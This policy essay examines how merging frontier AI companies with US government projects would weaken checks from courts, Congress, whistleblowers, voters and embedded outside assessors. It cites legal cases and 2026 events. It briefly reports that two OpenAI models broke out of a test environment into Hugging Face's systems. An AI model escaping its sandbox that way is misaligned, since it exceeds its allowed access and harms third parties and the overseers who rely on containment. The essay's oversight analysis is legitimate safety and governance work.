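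But companies and officials can collude without merging. After the September 2001 attacks, several large American phone companies helped the National Security Agency collect communications without warrants. Qwest, a smaller company, refused to hand over its customers' call records, but the others continued. The public found out only when newspapers began exposing the programme in late 2005. Customers sued, but Congress gave the companies immunity. Keeping companies separate from the government helps citizens only if a company has its own reason to object, such as customers who might leave.

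The usual answer to the second premise is that public bodies must obey laws that don't bind private companies. The US Constitution mostly restrains governments, so a private AI company can sack an employee for criticising it without violating the First Amendment, while a federal laboratory often couldn't. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, also covers corporations that the government controls.

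But public bodies are also exempt from some laws. California and New York couldn't enforce their AI safety laws against a federal project unless Congress agreed, and people it injured generally couldn't sue over its policy choices. The Freedom of Information Act exempts classified records, which would probably include most of what an AGI project produced. Citizens would therefore gain some legal rights against a public agency, but they could use few of them if the agency were secret.

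The third premise is partly true even without fusion. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own testing. Koch (2026) adds in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI later refused to tell members of Congress about other incidents. Stix and colleagues expect many of the dangers of secret internal use of AI to stay the same if companies merge with government projects.

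A government can reduce this ignorance by giving outsiders access, whoever owns the project. Fusion makes the problem harder because the government is best able to force a company to disclose what it is doing, but officials have less reason to use that power once they share responsibility for the project.

### When the Constitution binds a corporation

Much of the legal answer depends on whether a court would treat the hybrid as part of the government. The leading case is *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995). Michael Lebron, an artist, rented a billboard in New York's Pennsylvania Station for a display attacking the Coors brewing family's politics. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, rejected the display as political. Lebron argued that this violated the First Amendment. Amtrak replied that it was a private company, and the law that created it did state that it was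 not a government agency.

The Supreme Court ruled eight to one that Amtrak was part of the government for First Amendment purposes. Congress had created it by special law to pursue public goals, and the government had kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors, with the President directly appointing six of the nine. Congress could decide whether Amtrak counted as an agency under ordinary statutes, but it couldn't exempt Amtrak from the Constitution. Lebron still lost, because an appeals court later held that Amtrak could keep all political advertising off that billboard.

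| Arrangement | Would it meet the Lebron test? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full nationalization | Yes, if Congress creates a permanent public corporation | The government founds it and appoints its directors (an ordinary agency wouldn't need the test) |
| Joint board created by contract | Probably not | The company already existed, and officials may lack a permanent majority |
| Minority stake or golden share | No | The government can't appoint most of the directors |
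| Sanders's public fund | The fund would; the companies probably wouldn't | Congress would create the fund but not the companies, and half the votes isn't a majority |
| Soft nationalization | No | Contracts and orders don't give officials the board |
| Company-state | Probably not | The company controls the government's work, not the reverse |

The word "permanent" leaves a large gap for companies under temporary federal control. The Court distinguished Amtrak from Conrail, a freight railway, because the government's power to choose most of Conrail's directors would end once Conrail had repaid enough of its federal debt. In 2008 the government took control of the mortgage company Fannie Mae. A consultant there later claimed she lost her contract for criticising how it ran a mortgage-relief programme. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit ruled that she had no First Amendment claim against Fannie Mae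 because federal control was temporary, even though it had lasted nine years and had no end date. An AI researcher dismissed for criticising a company under a "temporary" emergency board could easily lose a First Amendment claim for the same reason.

Other rules partly fill the gap. Officials on a joint board would still have to obey the Constitution, and courts sometimes treat a company as part of the government when the two act together. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the Supreme Court applied the First Amendment to a company that owned a whole town, although later courts have applied that rule narrowly. In 2024, the Court held that officials can't coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike.

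Anyone who relies on these rules must prove what officials did, which is hard when the pressure is private. Also in 2024, the Court rejected a case about officials' pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs couldn't trace the removal of their posts to that pressure. Informal arrangements like the White House's request to Anthropic over Mythos are therefore the hardest for an outsider to challenge.

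### Congress and the courts

Congress's strongest power is over money, because a federal agency can't spend what Congress hasn't approved. A merged AI project might not need that approval. In the 1980s, officials in the Reagan administration got around this limit by secretly selling weapons to Iran and using some of the proceeds to fund Nicaraguan rebels whom Congress had refused to support. A joint board could do so openly, by paying for its work with customers' subscriptions. Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2026 was nearly twice NASA's budget, although much of that money presumably goes on compute. Congress could still tax the project or ban particular uses, but it would have to pass a law, and probably override a veto, instead of withholding funds.

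Committees can also subpoena documents and witnesses. A private company can't claim executive privilege, which presidents use to keep their advisers' discussions from Congress, but officials on a joint board would probably try. Subpoenas against those officials would also be hard to enforce. In 2012 the House held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt for withholding documents, and the Justice Department, which he ran, declined to prosecute him. Congress may therefore get more information from an AI company before a merger than after it.

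Courts can refuse to enforce an unlawful order, but only if someone who can show personal harm sues. Anthropic could challenge its blacklisting because it was a separate company that stood to lose business. After a merger, its executives would be unlikely to sue their own board, so the courts would lose the best-informed plaintiff. A citizen would find it much harder to show harm. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance because the lawyers and journalists who brought it couldn't show that the agency was about to intercept their calls.

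Officials can also ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal military secrets. The Supreme Court recognised this privilege in a 1953 case in which the Air Force had refused to give three widows its report on a bomber crash. The report became public decades later and described maintenance failures but few obvious secrets.

### Whistleblowers and the press

Whistleblowers and reporters can't block much by refusing, but Congress and the courts often have nothing to act on until one of them exposes an abuse. The chance of exposure depends on how many people know. Suppose 500 employees know about an abuse, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. If AI does most of the work and only 30 people know, the chance falls to 26 per cent. If the threat of prison also cuts each person's chance to 0.2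 per cent, it falls to 6 per cent.

Fusion could cause both changes. An employee who leaks a private company's secrets risks dismissal and a lawsuit, but leaking classified information is often a crime. Newspapers have strong protection when they publish such material, as the Supreme Court confirmed in the Pentagon Papers case in 1971, but their sources don't.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, its contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers dispute this, and one says managers told him that he talked too much to outside safety groups. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, sees the firings as evidence that companies police their safety staff more strictly than themselves. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but the firings may make other employees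 more careful about what they tell evaluators.

The 2013 law that protects whistleblowers who work for government contractors covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests extending it to anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This would help in AI, where a worrying test result often doesn't point to a specific harm. Congress would need to write the protection carefully for government employees, because the First Amendment generally doesn't protect what they say as part of their jobs, which could include a safety researcher's warning.

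### What AI staff asked for in July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which soon had 1,224 signatures. Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warn that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They say society "may need the option to buy time", but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

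The statement asks for the ability to slow down later, but not for a slowdown now. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that this plays down the danger of extinction. The mild wording probably helped attract senior people, including Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement.

Mowshowitz quotes one count in which 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) counted 267 anonymous signatories out of 1,134 in a copy of the list made on the first day. Nearly a quarter is a lot for a statement that the signatories' own employers supported, though some may simply like their privacy.

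The appeal is weak evidence that staff can restrain their companies, because the companies agreed with it and nobody threatened to stop work. It is better evidence that a company sometimes wants the state to have more power over it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. One OpenAI signatory noted that an agreement among the companies might also break antitrust law. The companies want a neutral body to verify that their competitors have slowed down too.

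The result could be ordinary regulation or a step towards fusion. If Congress set a public limit and inspectors enforced it, the companies could still challenge the limit or its enforcement in court. But if officials and chief executives privately agreed on the pace of research, they would be making that decision as a joint board. IFP, a think tank, followed the appeal with proposals, including one to work with China on guidelines for rapid capability growth and ways to verify compliance. An agreement that China can check would have to be at least partly visible to outsiders.

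Staff have sometimes forced a company to change course. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. But other companies took over the work, and in spring 2026 Google accepted the Defense Department's "any lawful governmental purpose" terms.

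Nationalization would weaken staff further. They could still resign, but federal employees can't legally strike, and in 1981 President Reagan fired more than 11,000 air traffic controllers for striking. AI may reduce staff leverage whoever owns the company. According to Nolan, Anthropic said in June that Claude already wrote the large majority of the code the company adds to its systems.

### Voters, states and allies

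Voters can remove a President or change control of Congress, but only on fixed dates and only if they know whom to blame. In AI 2027, the government's candidate avoids saying who controls the AIs and wins anyway. Votes also cover many issues at once, so someone who dislikes a secret AI project may still vote for the President because of the economy. If both parties' leaders sit on the project's board, voters may have no candidate who opposes it.

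State and local governments give people a more direct veto. A county can refuse planning permission for a data centre, and local opposition has already delayed or stopped some. But a federal project could be built on federal land, where local planning rules generally don't apply, so fusion could remove the veto that residents have over a private company's data centre.

Allied governments can withhold chipmaking equipment, sites and access to customers. The European Union can also fine companies that break its AI Act, but the Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. European regulators would therefore keep some influence over a merged American project if it also sold ordinary products in Europe, but very little if it stopped selling its best models and used them only for national security.

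### Which decision right does each safeguard protect?

A published Spec protects the public's interest in who writes the AI's instructions by letting people see whether the AI must obey the law when its commander tells it not to, and object to changes. Forethought wants the Spec and government contracts to include rules against helping with coups. Publication is easy, but it doesn't show that the model follows the Spec or that the armed forces use the same version as everyone else. A law could require the project to publish the rules for classified versions too, leaving out only operational details. Few of those rules would need to be secret, since publishing a rule against helping the President cancel an election, for example, would give nothing away to China.

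Giving the legislature and the opposition access to models protects the right over release and access, because it stops a government from keeping the best models for political advice to itself. But access is of limited use to people who can't discuss what they find. After a 2003 briefing on the NSA's warrantless surveillance, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice President Cheney that he couldn't evaluate the program because he wasn't allowed to consult staff or lawyers. He put a copy of the letter in a safe.

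Forethought recommends building technical expertise within the legislature as well as the executive. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. A new office staffed by AI experts with security clearances could help both parties interpret the project's records. The minority would need its own right to consult those experts, since the majority might prefer not to know what the records show.

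Expiry dates limit the powers that a government takes in an emergency, such as command of private compute, only if those powers lapse unless Congress votes to keep them. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a President can renew an emergency every year without a vote, and presidents have renewed the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than 45 years. Congress can vote to end an emergency early, but the President can veto that decision, as Trump did twice in 2019 over his emergency at the Mexican border.

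However, an expiry date alone can't undo everything done under a temporary power. Suppose a law gives a joint board control of the companies' chips for 12 months. The board could hand back the chips on time but keep the model it had trained with them. The law would also need to specify who gets the model's weights when the power lapses, and whether the board may keep using them.

None of these measures protects the right to appoint and remove the project's chiefs. Senate confirmation and fixed terms would help, provided the President couldn't dismiss them at will.

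### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors have no decision rights, but they can tell others how the company is using its own. Until recently, they mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In September 2026 Amodei promised to put assessors inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman called the idea great. Later that month the leading companies signed a White House accord committing them to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Presumably nobody can enforce the accord, since Trump called it "morally binding".

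In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Сизов (2026) reports the main terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their publications but can demand redactions in narrow categories that it set in advance. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

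A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors, on tighter terms:

| Assessor | What it can examine | What the company can keep out of print |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, much as Anthropic's own risk teams can | Customer data, legal advice, model architecture and similar preset categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | Confidential information, though not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
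| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests, for six weeks | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Confidential information |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses its right to explain publicly the limits on its work. That right matters because the limits are considerable. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches the team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive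 conversation, which would probably deter a frightened employee from talking.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access isn't "employee-like". OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will report which ones OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. The most serious restriction is that it can't publish results about internal-only models, which may be OpenAI's most powerful. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company will at least see them.

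Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that this falls well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that principles the company had set out in September give it time to fix problems before assessors publish. A short delay is sensible for a security flaw, but less so for evidence that the company has broken a promise.

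The first results from Anthropic are mixed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An outsider with good access had therefore publicly disagreed with the company on an important question.

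On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For that assessment, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, a wider scope than the categories it had announced for the embedded team. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to describe what was missing, so readers know how much they have to rely on its judgement.

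In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The piece appeared before Anthropic published its terms, and METR's November review suggests that METR can expose a disagreement. But METR can't stop anything, and Gyges is right that Anthropic could end the arrangement.

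Fusion would make this weakness worse. A company that expels an assessor today has to worry that regulators, customers and Congress will ask why. A joint board could classify the findings and withdraw the assessors' security clearances, and the regulator might already have a seat on the board. For assessors to survive a merger, Congress would have to give them access by law, pay them from a budget the board doesn't control, and let them take their unredacted reports to members of both parties.
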